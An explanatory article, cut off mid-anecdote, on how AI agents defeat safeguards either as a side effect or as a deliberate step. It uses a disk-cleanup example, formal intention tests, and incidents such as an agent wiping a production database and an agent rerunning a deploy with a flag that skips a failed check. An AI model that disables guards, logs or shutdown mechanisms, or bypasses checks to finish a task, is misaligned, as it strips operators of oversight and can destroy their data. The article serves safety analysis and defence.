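# Incidental and targeted circumvention of safeguards by goal-directed agents

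## Two ways a plan can defeat a safeguard

In AI safety, an AI agent circumvents a safeguard when its actions stop a protective measure from doing its job, whatever the reason for those actions. In incidental circumvention, the agent takes an ordinary step towards its goal and the safeguard fails as a side effect; nothing else in the plan depends on that failure. In targeted circumvention, the plan contains a step because that step defeats the safeguard. This has become a practical concern now that companies give AI systems direct access to their servers, code and accounts, where a single command can stop a log or erase a backup.

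### Agents, plans and safeguards

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international meeting in May 2026, describes an AI that can plan how to achieve goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, gives a loose list of properties instead. For example, an agent can accomplish a goal without precise instructions on how to do it, and it acts "as if in the pursuit of a particular objective". Calling a program goal-directed likewise describes a pattern in its behaviour and leaves open whether it has anything like wishes.

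Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure it by comparing how well a model does on a task with how well it could have done. A score of 0 means the model did no better than random choice, and 1 means it made full use of its abilities. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 fell short of 1, even on the simple task of building towers from a few blocks. That is not always a defect, since they point out that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money but not by fraud. An agent that used every available means would also use the ones its operators had meant to rule out.

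A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent chooses to reach a goal. Classical planning, an older branch of AI, makes this idea precise. Weld and Etzioni (1994) used it in *The First Law of Robotics* to ask how a software agent could avoid doing harm. Each action comes with a list of everything it changes in the world. The planner adds an action because one of those changes is useful, either for the goal itself or because it makes a later action possible. The action's other changes happen too, whether or not they are useful.

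The plan space is the set of all plans an agent could carry out or consider in a given situation. It is usually vast, and nobody thinks of most of the plans in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, based an argument on this idea in a 2023 essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. The essay asks readers to imagine drawing plans at random from all those that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and keeping only the ones that achieve some very ambitious goal. On this view, the danger of advanced AI comes from the plans themselves, not from some murky property of the agent that carries them out.

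A safeguard, as the term is used here, is anything that people put in place to limit, record or stop what an agent does. This is slightly broader than the definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a protective measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Read strictly, that definition would exclude audit logs, which keep a record but prevent nothing by themselves. Other examples of safeguards are access checks, off switches and sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that restrict an agent's access to, say, the internet or certain files.

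### A server with a full disk

Weld and Etzioni begin with a software robot, or "softbot", whose operator tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. They conclude that "not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good".

Their story has no safeguards. Suppose the server's disk holds 1,000 gigabytes, of which 950 are in use, so the agent has to free more than 50 gigabytes to get below 90%. Suppose also that the server has two safeguards. The first is an audit log that records every command the agent runs. It doesn't block any commands, so it doesn't obstruct the task. The second is a deletion guard, which does obstruct the task because it rejects any attempt to delete certain large files, including 120 gigabytes of old disk images.

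In plan A, the agent lists the folders by size, finds a scratch folder with 70 gigabytes of mostly temporary files, and deletes the folder. Disk use falls to 88% and the task is complete. However, the audit log's records, about one gigabyte, were stored in a subfolder of that scratch folder. Logging stops because the subfolder no longer exists.

In plan B, the agent lists the largest files and chooses to delete the disk images. The guard would block the deletion, so the agent switches off the guard and then deletes the images, which reduces disk use to 83%.

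| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | List folders; delete the scratch folder | List files; switch off the guard; delete the disk images |
| Disk use afterwards | 88% | 83% |
| Safeguard that is down | Audit log | Deletion guard |
| What the step that brought it down contributes to the task | Frees 70 gigabytes | Makes the next deletion possible |
| Kind of circumvention | Incidental | Targeted |

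An operator who checked only the server's final state would find a safeguard down under either plan. The plans differ in why they include the step that disabled it. Plan A includes the deletion because it frees space, and the same commands would have worked just as well if the log had kept its records on another disk. In plan B, the command that switches off the guard frees no space and is there only because the deletion after it would otherwise fail. A formal test of intention has to capture this difference, and can make the comparison exact.

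Whether circumvention is targeted or incidental depends on the plan, not the safeguard. An agent that deletes the log's storage to leave no record of its commands is engaged in targeted circumvention, even though it uses the same command as in plan A. Conversely, if an agent restarts the server to clear temporary files and the guard fails to start again, the circumvention is incidental. It can be incidental even when the agent foresees the damage. If the agent noticed the log's files in the scratch folder and deleted the folder anyway, losing the log was still a side effect, though arguably worse than an oversight.

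### Incidental is not harmless, and targeted is not malicious

The word "incidental" describes how a safeguard failed, not how much damage follows. Plan A could easily do more damage than plan B. The disk images in plan B may have been worthless, and an administrator who finds the guard off can turn it back on. A missing log can go unnoticed for weeks, and during that time nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. Operators often rely on defence in depth, using several independent layers of protection so that the others still hold when one fails. Plan A removes one of those layers without anyone having decided to remove it.

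Something close to plan A happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. An AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The outage lasted 30 hours. The company's founder explained in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the cloud provider's interface let a single call delete both without confirmation.

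Only the loss of the backups resembles plan A. The agent chose, mistakenly, to delete the volume, and this also deleted the backups, just as deleting the scratch folder deleted the log's records. Unlike a log or a guard, a backup limits the damage from an agent's errors rather than what the agent can do. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that the provider eventually recovered the data. The harm was therefore smaller than it first looked, though thirty hours without service is still serious for a side effect.

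An agent can target a safeguard without being hostile to its operators, though the word "targeted" suggests hostility. In plan B, the agent is working on exactly the task that the administrator gave it. An administrator might even ask an agent to switch off the guard for an hour of maintenance. The agent would then be defeating a safeguard as an end in itself, with full permission.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by Anthropic's engineers about the company's coding agent, describes the ordinary version of plan B. It lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is an honest mistake about how far the action reaches, as when the agent assumes that only a test uses a shared resource. This kind of error leads to plan A. Another is what the engineers call overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but deletes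 something it judged to be in the way or uses a credential it happened to find. The engineers write that such cases are hard to catch because "there's no hostile reasoning" to detect. In an example adapted from the company's internal incident log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. This is targeted circumvention, and the agent was most likely trying to finish the job.

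The other two reasons on the list are instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a goal of the model's own. Either could also lead to a step against a safeguard, so a targeted step is compatible with hostility but does not establish it. The same caution applies to experiments. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found that AI agents took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route was blocked, but their label for this behaviour refers only to the type of action, not to any particular cause.

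Plan B still puts the agent and its operators in conflict, in a sense. For one step, the agent's search for disk space becomes a search for a way past the deletion guard the operators installed. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that as soon as anyone proposes a safety measure, designers should ask how to keep it from creating such a conflict. His advice concerns AI far more capable than a disk-cleaning program, but the deletion guard is a small example of the problem he described. In plan A, the audit log fails even though it creates no such conflict.

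### Why the difference matters

Plan A happens mostly because of how the server is laid out. Somebody put the log's records next to disposable files, and the agent either did not check or did not treat the records as a reason to stop. A nightly clean-up script that does no planning could have done the same damage. Plan B requires an agent that chooses a step for what the step makes possible, and it also requires an obstacle. If the guard had not covered the disk images, the agent could have deleted them and left the guard alone.

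This affects what an investigator should look for. Plan B includes a command that acts only on the guard, and a reviewer who reads through the commands has a fair chance of spotting it. Plan A's commands look like routine housekeeping and show no signs of bad intent, because there was none. The evidence of plan A is the gap in the log, which a reviewer will notice only by checking whether the log is still running.

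A fix for one problem may also do nothing for the other. Moving the log's records to a separate disk makes plan A harmless but doesn't affect plan B. A warning might also be enough for plan A, because the agent can spare the log's subfolder and still free 69 gigabytes, which is enough for the task. In plan B, the agent would learn little from a similar warning about the guard, since it switched the guard off because it knew what the guard does. The administrator would do better to remove the agent's permission to change the guard's settings, or to point it to files it may delete.

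It is harder to say how common each kind is. Among all the plans that would bring disk use below 90%, the share that would leave a safeguard disabled may depend on which kind of circumvention one counts, which plans one includes, and how one weights them.

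## Telling a side effect from a deliberate aim

In everyday language, the agent in plan B meant to disable the deletion guard, and the agent in plan A did not mean to break the audit log. Computer scientists have tried for decades to make intention precise enough for software, but they have not agreed on a definition. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt "the road to hell" in their textbook on multi-agent systems.

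One recent definition suits safeguards well because it concerns an agent's reasons for acting, and an observer can sometimes test it without looking inside the agent.

### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by comparing the action an agent took with another it could have taken. The agent intended to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome.

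In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, Bob would not set the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still set it. The loss of the car is therefore a side effect, even though Bob foresaw it.

The formal version uses expected utility (EU), which is how good the agent expects the results to be, averaged over what might happen. Let π be the plan the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The condition is:

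EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed at the values it has under π)

The left side is what the agent expects from its actual plan, π, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative, π′, if the outcomes in Y came about anyway. If the right side is at least as large, the agent preferred π to π′ in order to bring about Y.

The inequality alone counts too many outcomes as intended. A guaranteed insurance payment satisfies it for Bob, but so does a guaranteed payment together with a destroyed car, because the car makes no difference to him. Ward and colleagues therefore require Y to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. An agent intends an outcome only if it belongs to some minimal set. The payment satisfies the inequality by itself, so the pair is not minimal and the destroyed car is excluded.

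An agent does not intend an outcome in a case where chance would have produced it anyway. Suppose a recommender system shows addictive videos to keep people watching, and one user falls asleep with the app running. The system does not intend that user's viewing time, because the viewing time would have been the same whatever it showed. In the same way, an agent that switches off a guard every night does not intend the guard to be down on a night when the guard would have crashed by itself.

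The definition builds on an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They also showed that whether someone intends a result can depend heavily on which alternatives are considered, which they call the reference set. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only intends to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents instead.

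### Plans A and B in numbers

Suppose the agent on the example server gets 1 point if disk use falls below 90%, loses 0.01 points for every command it runs, and has no other goals.

Plan A takes two commands and is worth 0.98. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent could also delete the scratch folder but spare the log's subfolder, which we suppose takes one extra command and is therefore worth 0.97. If the log were certain to fail whatever the agent did, these alternatives would still be worth 0 and 0.97. Both are less than plan A, so breaking the log was no part of the agent's reason for choosing it. If disk use were certain to fall below 90%, however, doing nothing would be worth 1, which is more than plan A, so the agent does intend to free the space.

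Plan B takes three commands and is worth 0.97. Suppose the agent overlooked the scratch folder, so plan A was not an option. Without the command that switches off the guard, plan B would have the agent list the files and try to delete the disk images. The guard would block the deletion, and the agent would end up with −0.02. If the guard were certain to be off, the same two commands would succeed and be worth 0.98. Because that is more than plan B is worth, the agent intends the guard to be off.

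| Plan followed | Outcome made certain | Alternative | Value of the alternative, before and after | Does the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.98) | Log down | Spare the log's subfolder | 0.97, then 0.97 | No |
| A (0.98) | Disk use below 90% | Do nothing | 0, then 1 | Yes |
| B (0.97) | Guard off | Delete the images without touching the guard | −0.02, then 0.98 | Yes |
| B (0.97) | Disk use below 90% | Do nothing | 0, then 1 | Yes |

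Whether the agent counts as intending the guard to be off depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. If doing nothing were the only alternative, the agent would not count as intending this, because an idle agent frees no space even on an unguarded server. An analyst therefore has to include the plan that leaves out only the suspicious step.

Adding plan A to the reference set would cause a different problem. Plan A is worth more than plan B even with no outcome made certain, so the empty set would satisfy the inequality and the agent would count as intending nothing. The definition explains why an agent prefers its plan to the alternatives, and it fails when a better one was available. This limits its use for today's AI agents, which often choose clumsy plans.

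### Paths in a causal diagram

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to the agent's utility. An engineer can check for such a path using only a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, without knowing what the agent would give up for each result.

On the example server, such a path runs through the guard. The agent's decision can switch off the guard, which lets the agent delete the images, lowering disk use and earning the point. An arrow also runs from the decision to the log, but none leads from the log towards the utility, so the engineer can rule out an intention to break the log without assigning any numbers.

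The criterion is much weaker as evidence that an agent did intend something. Where a path exists, Ward and colleagues show only that the agent would intend the outcome for some choice of the model's numerical values. Suppose an operator reads the log live and halts any agent that deletes large folders. A path then runs from the log, through the operator, to disk use. The engineer can no longer rule out a deliberate attack on the log, but an agent that knows nothing of the operator could still break the log by accident.

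Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, had already found the same criterion for what they call an instrumental control incentive. A decision problem has this incentive if the agent can gain utility by influencing a given variable. The test is whether expected utility would change, under every optimal policy, if the agent's decision could change that variable while everything else the decision affects stayed the same.

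The main example of an instrumental control incentive is a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The system has this incentive on users' later opinions, because it can shift them and they affect what users click. It has no such incentive on users' original opinions. Controlling those would also be valuable, but the system cannot affect them. The concept also excludes side effects, because even if every optimal policy changes a variable in a particular way, the agent has no such incentive on it unless the variable affects the agent's utility.

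Intention and incentive share a graphical criterion, but an incentive is part of the situation, while an intention depends on the plan the agent has chosen. The path through the guard exists under both plan A and plan B, but only plan B uses it. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a diagram doesn't show the relative strength of incentives, and that the analyst must already know what causes what. For example, an administrator who has forgotten that the log's records are in the scratch folder will draw the wrong diagram.

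### Does the agent change course?

We can't read a language model's utility function directly, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of their definition of intention. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and watches whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the agent had intended that outcome.

An operator could try this on the server by giving the agent the same job with the guard already off. An agent that would otherwise follow plan B should now skip the command that disables the guard. An agent following plan A should still delete the scratch folder if the log is already broken. The behavioural version agrees with the original definition if the agent always makes the best choice in the changed situation and prefers its plan to an alternative only when the plan is strictly better.

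An agent's response to a failed attempt can also help show whether it was aiming to disable the safeguard. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several roles that intentions play, following work by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque in 1990. An intention poses a problem that the agent must solve, and the agent tracks whether it has succeeded. If the command to switch off the guard fails, an agent pursuing plan B will probably look for another way. An agent pursuing plan A has no reason to check whether the log has stopped, or to try again if it is still running.

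One early demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player should collect a coin that normally sits at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course when the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin.

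The first CoinRun agent suggests a difficult case for safeguards. An agent might learn in training to start every clean-up job by switching off the guard, because jobs that started that way succeeded. If it then ran the same command on a server where the guard was already off, the test would show no intention, even though the agent learned the habit only because it defeats guards. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a similar problem with agents that learn from reward without building a model of the world. One legal definition of intent requires only that someone wants a result, believes an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Reward during training could stand in for the wanting, but it is less clear that such an agent believes anything about what its actions cause.

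Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised on the aspirin instead. By the behavioural test, it had intended the user to get medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but kept going if the user said "apple".

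GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues leave open whether that conclusion is a mistake. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the test wrongly finds an intention. Or it may have known from the start, and the explicit mention led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In that case, the test may be right about GPT-4's intention. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than establish that the user would know how to make C-4 whatever GPT-4 did.

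The same thing could easily happen on the server. If a message told the agent that the guard was already off, the agent might infer that somebody had tampered with the system or that it was being tested. If it then behaved differently, the operator would not know which piece of information had caused the change. It would be safer to switch the guard off without telling the agent and let it discover this during its normal work.

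*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later turned the test into benchmarks for whether language models have consistent intentions. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings, such as an assistant that decides which messages a chief executive sees. They varied 12 features of each setting, including whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its intended result. If a model takes the action just as often when it cannot work, the model is probably not acting to get that result.

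That feature had a smaller effect than four others: whether the model had a stated goal, whether its goals conflicted with people's, whether its instructions warned against misaligned behaviour, and whether they encouraged it to act independently. Features that should matter to a strategic agent explained about as much of the behaviour as the other features did. This is a reason to be careful about treating every forbidden act as strategic, though the settings did not focus on technical safeguards like the guard.

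### Finding the means within a whole plan

Ward and colleagues treat a plan as a single choice, whereas Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) treat it as a list of actions and their effects, as in classical planning. Their paper, *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, is about the ethics of plans. Under the principle of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, causing a harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

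To test whether an effect is a means, they erase it from one or more of the actions that produce it and run the plan again, skipping any action that has become impossible. If the plan now misses its goal, the effect was a means to that goal. When they erase "the log stops" from plan A, disk use still falls to 88%, so that effect was not a means. When they erase "the guard is off" from plan B, the images can't be deleted and disk use stays at 95%, so that effect was a means.

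Erasing one occurrence of an effect at a time does not always show whether a plan depends on that effect. In one example, a plan makes an object visible by switching on a lamp and lighting a candle. Either one lights the room, so the object stays visible unless both effects are erased. An agent that stopped the guard's process and also emptied its list of protected files would present the same difficulty. Erasing every occurrence at once does not solve the problem either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, while removing one changes it.

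The check must therefore cover every combination, and the number grows quickly, with more than a million for 20 commands that each disable the same safeguard. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for harmful means is co-NP-complete. Someone who finds an incriminating combination can quickly demonstrate the problem, but nobody knows a fast general method for showing that a long plan contains none. Checking whether each action is acceptable in itself takes only polynomial time. Checking whether a plan reaches the best possible outcome is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

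The check is trivial for plan B, which has only one command against the guard. A bigger obstacle in practice is that the method needs a complete list of what each command does, which real servers lack.

The rule against harmful means also has a gap, because it considers only harms that remain at the end of the plan. An agent could switch off the guard, delete the images and switch the guard back on, and its plan would pass. Under the underlying test for means, switching off the guard would still count as a means, because the guard had to be off for the deletion. An operator who cares about safeguards should therefore apply that test to every safeguard the plan touches, including any that the agent restores afterwards.

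### Side effects the agent foresees

None of these tests treats a foreseen side effect as intended, but the law is often stricter. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes direct intent, where someone aims at a result, from oblique intent, where the result is an almost certain side effect of what they aim at. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to claim insurance on it. He does not need the passengers to die, but he knows that they will if the bomb explodes. In England and Wales, a jury may infer intent to kill if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it.

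Ashton adds that the plan does not have to be likely to succeed, as long as success would almost certainly cause the side effect. A bomber can therefore obliquely intend the side effects of an explosion even if the bomb is unreliable. Similarly, an agent might doubt that it has permission to delete the scratch folder but know that deleting it would destroy the log. If it tries anyway, then by Ashton's definition it obliquely intends to destroy the log.

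This is still incidental circumvention, but the agent's knowledge affects how excusable the behaviour is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* warns against treating a harm as permissible just because nobody intended it. The good result must also be important enough to justify the harm, and the person must try to minimise the harm. An agent that knew about the log and could have spared it with one extra command would fail the second condition.

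Ashton argues that oblique intent deserves particular attention in algorithms because they are more likely to cause criminal harm as a side effect than as an aim. Oblique intent may also be easier for a court to establish, since the court does not always need to determine the algorithm's aim. This suggests that operators should record what an agent knew about a safeguard separately from whether the agent targeted it.

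People tend to confuse how bad a result was with whether it was intended. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An investigator who is angry about a missing log might conclude that the agent meant to destroy it, when the only evidence is that the loss was serious.

### How finely to describe the safeguard

Philosophers who write about double effect have long argued over the problem of closeness, which is that some harms are so closely connected to a person's means that it seems absurd to call them side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

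Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show how the problem arises in a formal model. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person who pulled the lever intended the collision but not the death, since only the collision stops the trolley. If a single variable covers both, they intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and conclude that intention depends on the choice of model.

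Suppose the guard in plan B protects customer records as well as disk images. If one variable represents the whole guard, the agent intends all of it to be off. If each kind of file has its own variable, the agent intends only that the images lose their protection, and the exposure of the customer records is a side effect of the same command. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a logical theory of what agents intend, gives some support to the second, more detailed description. It limits an agent's intentions to matters that belong to the problem the agent is trying to solve, so the agent can intend one thing without intending everything that follows from it.

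This need not change how one classifies plan B. The plan requires part of the guard's job to fail, and that is enough to make the circumvention targeted, however the rest of the damage is described. Warren Quinn proposed a similar revision of the doctrine of double effect. He asked whether an agent deliberately involves someone in its plan because their involvement is useful, even if the harm to them is not. Similarly, the agent in plan B acts on the guard because doing so is useful, and the exposure of customer records is part of the resulting damage. An incident report should list that exposure separately, since the agent may not have known about it.

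### Several reasons at once

Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate. She intends all three, but guaranteeing her any one of them whether or not she donated would not stop her donating. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be intended together. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter, which the minimality condition correctly leaves out of the set.

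An agent could have mixed reasons for plan A. Suppose it gets 1 point for the disk space, as before, and 0.5 more if no record of its commands remains. Plan A is now worth 1.48. Doing nothing would be worth 1 if the space were certain to become free and 0.5 if the log were certain to fail, so neither outcome alone would make doing nothing as good as plan A. If both were certain, doing nothing would be worth 1.5, more than plan A, so the two outcomes together form a minimal set. The agent therefore intends to break the log, and the circumvention is targeted.

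A behavioural test that changes one outcome at a time would miss that the agent has two reasons for deleting the folder. If an operator broke the log in advance, the agent would still delete the folder to free space, and if the operator freed the space instead, the agent would still delete it to destroy the log. The operator would have to bring about both outcomes in advance to reveal both reasons. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every relevant set of outcomes is infeasible in practice, and for CoinRun they checked only the coin.

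The operator could instead offer an easier way to do the job, such as a large folder of temporary files, unrelated to the log, that the agent can delete with one command. An agent that only wants space should delete that folder, but one that also wants to avoid leaving a record still has a reason to delete the scratch folder.

### What the step is for and whose goal it serves

The tests so far concern what the safeguard's failure contributes to a plan. It is a separate question whether the plan's final goal is the task that somebody assigned or a goal of the agent's own. The two are easy to confuse because a deliberate attack on a safeguard looks like rebellion. All four combinations are possible:

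| | Assigned task | A goal of the agent's own |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | The agent deletes the scratch folder to free space, and the log fails | The agent stores files for a project nobody asked for, and they fill the log's disk |
| Targeted | The agent switches off the guard so that it can free space | The agent stops the log to hide the project |

An agent intends the means it chooses even when its final goal is good. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. The same reasoning applies to a robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee. It also applies to a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task, which Anthropic called "recklessness" in a September 2026 review of its models' behaviour.

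The operator can use the behavioural test to help answer both questions by changing different things in advance. Switching the guard off shows whether the agent was trying to disable it. Freeing the disk space helps to show why, because an agent that was only doing its job should then leave the guard alone. If it still tries to disable the guard, the assigned task does not explain its behaviour.

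Even that would not prove that the agent had a goal of its own, because it might be confused. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on the Alignment Forum, researchers saw models disable a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, even when told not to. Closer study suggested that the models were confused, although their behavior had looked like self-preservation. For a similar reason, Järviniemi and colleagues chose "unsanctioned" over "misaligned" to describe what they observed. "Misaligned" suggests that a model's values differ from people's, and the behavior often had other plausible explanations.

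*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, treats finding the cause of an AI agent's worrying behaviour as a research problem of its own. It provides six environments in which agents behave this way, so that investigators can practise working out whether the cause is malign intent or something more ordinary, such as a misunderstanding. Investigators can often tell from an agent's plan alone that a command targeted a safeguard, but they may need many more experiments to learn what the agent was ultimately trying to achieve.

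## How ordinary task steps disable safeguards as a side effect

In plan A, a single command freed 70 gigabytes and stopped the audit log. Classical planning describes such a command by what must be true before the agent can use it and by what it changes. *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (2024) represents an action as a triple (pre, eff⁺, eff⁻): its preconditions, the statements it makes true and the statements it makes false.

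To delete the scratch folder, the agent needs permission, and the folder must exist. Deleting it brings disk use below 90%, but also removes the temporary files and the log's subfolder. Only the drop in disk use serves the task.

Incidental circumvention therefore requires only that the task change a component the safeguard relies on. In plan A this component is a folder, but it could equally be a password. An agent that replaces an old password during routine maintenance may lock out a backup program that still uses it, even if the agent doesn't know the program exists. A longer plan changes more components, so it is more likely to change one that a safeguard relies on.

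### Checking an action before adding it

Weld and Etzioni wanted planners to catch such effects in advance. Their main tool is a constraint called "dont-disturb", which names a condition C that the agent must never make false. If W₀ is the state of the world at the start and W₁ to Wₙ are the states after each of the plan's n actions, the rule is:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in every Wⱼ, for j from 1 to n

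Dont-disturb constraints do not require an agent to repair anything that was already broken. If the log was down when the job began, the agent may leave it down. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another. They take priority over orders, so an agent told to free space should refuse if it can only do so by deleting valuable files.

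An operator could protect the log in plan A with the constraint "the log's subfolder exists, or the log is on another disk". Before the planner adds the deletion, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. The deletion would remove the subfolder, and the log is not on another disk, so this would break the constraint. The planner then has to respond in one of four ways.

| Response | When the planner can use it | Plan A |
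|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The harmful effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, because the subfolder exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner can make that condition false first | Lock the subfolder, if the deletion command skips locked folders |
| Evade | The planner can make another part of the constraint true | Move the log to another disk, then delete the scratch folder |
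| Refuse | Always | Leave out the deletion and look for another way to free space |

To avoid the problem, the agent must take an extra step just to keep the safeguard working. A reviewer who noticed that the agent had changed the log's settings might mistake this step for tampering.

The check takes little compute, and its running time for each constraint grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The increase in total search time is harder to predict, because a planner that rejects an easy action may have to search much further for a safe plan and might never find one. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem. Its planner learns from its own search which states lead inevitably to a forbidden condition, so it can discard them early.

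### Safeguards that may be down for a while

Some conditions only need to hold when the agent has finished. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, which is acceptable as long as it compresses them again afterward. Weld and Etzioni call this kind of constraint "restore". Their planner first finds a plan for the task without considering clean-up, then adds clean-up goals. If it can't achieve one of these goals, it abandons that goal and tries the next. A direct order also overrides a restore constraint.

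With only a restore constraint on the log, the agent could delete the scratch folder, create a new subfolder and restart logging. The log would be running at the end, but the old records would be gone and there would be no record of what the agent did in between. A log has to work continuously, so a restore constraint suits it poorly. The constraint is better suited to a backup program that runs once a night, provided the agent finishes before the backup starts.

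Planning in two stages can also cause unnecessary damage. Because the planner does not consider tidiness when it chooses an action, it might choose a deletion that it can't undo even when a harmless action would free the same space.

### What the check misses

The dont-disturb check can fail to reject plan A for two reasons. The description of the deletion might not mention the log, so the check finds no harmful effect. Or the description might be complete, but nobody wrote a constraint for the log.

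Weld and Etzioni's method assumes that neither happens. Their method also requires a complete list of the changes each action makes, and they end by asking how to do without complete information. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines classical planning as planning for a world that is fully observable, deterministic and static. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex real setting is inevitably incomplete. Agents built on language models usually have no explicit list of effects and rely on what they have learned about commands and what they can see on the server.

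*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses the second failure by defining negative side effects in terms of how a plan affects other agents' ability to act. A planner using this definition might detect that an administrator can no longer read the log, even if nobody had listed the log as something to protect. But it would still need information that the deletion affects the log.

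### Unforeseen, foreseen and ignored side effects

An agent may break a safeguard because it did not foresee the damage or because it did not care. In the scoring used earlier, plan A is worth 0.98 points and sparing the log's subfolder is worth 0.97. Suppose the agent thinks the deletion will break the log with probability p and counts a broken log as a loss of w points. Plan A is then worth 0.98 − pw, so the agent should spare the subfolder if pw is more than 0.01.

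If p is close to zero, the side effect is unforeseen, as in the honest mistakes that Anthropic's engineers describe. If the agent cares about the log, even a slight suspicion can prevent the damage. With w at 0.5, for example, the agent should leave the subfolder alone once p is above 2%.

If p is close to 1, the agent foresees the side effect. It may still go ahead if w is small, such as 0.005, because it considers the loss too small to justify an extra command. If w is zero, the agent ignores the side effect completely, so better information about the server, such as another reminder of where the log's records are, will change nothing.

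### A clean-up that took the backups with it

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes using the coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in February 2026. He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of his existing servers and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

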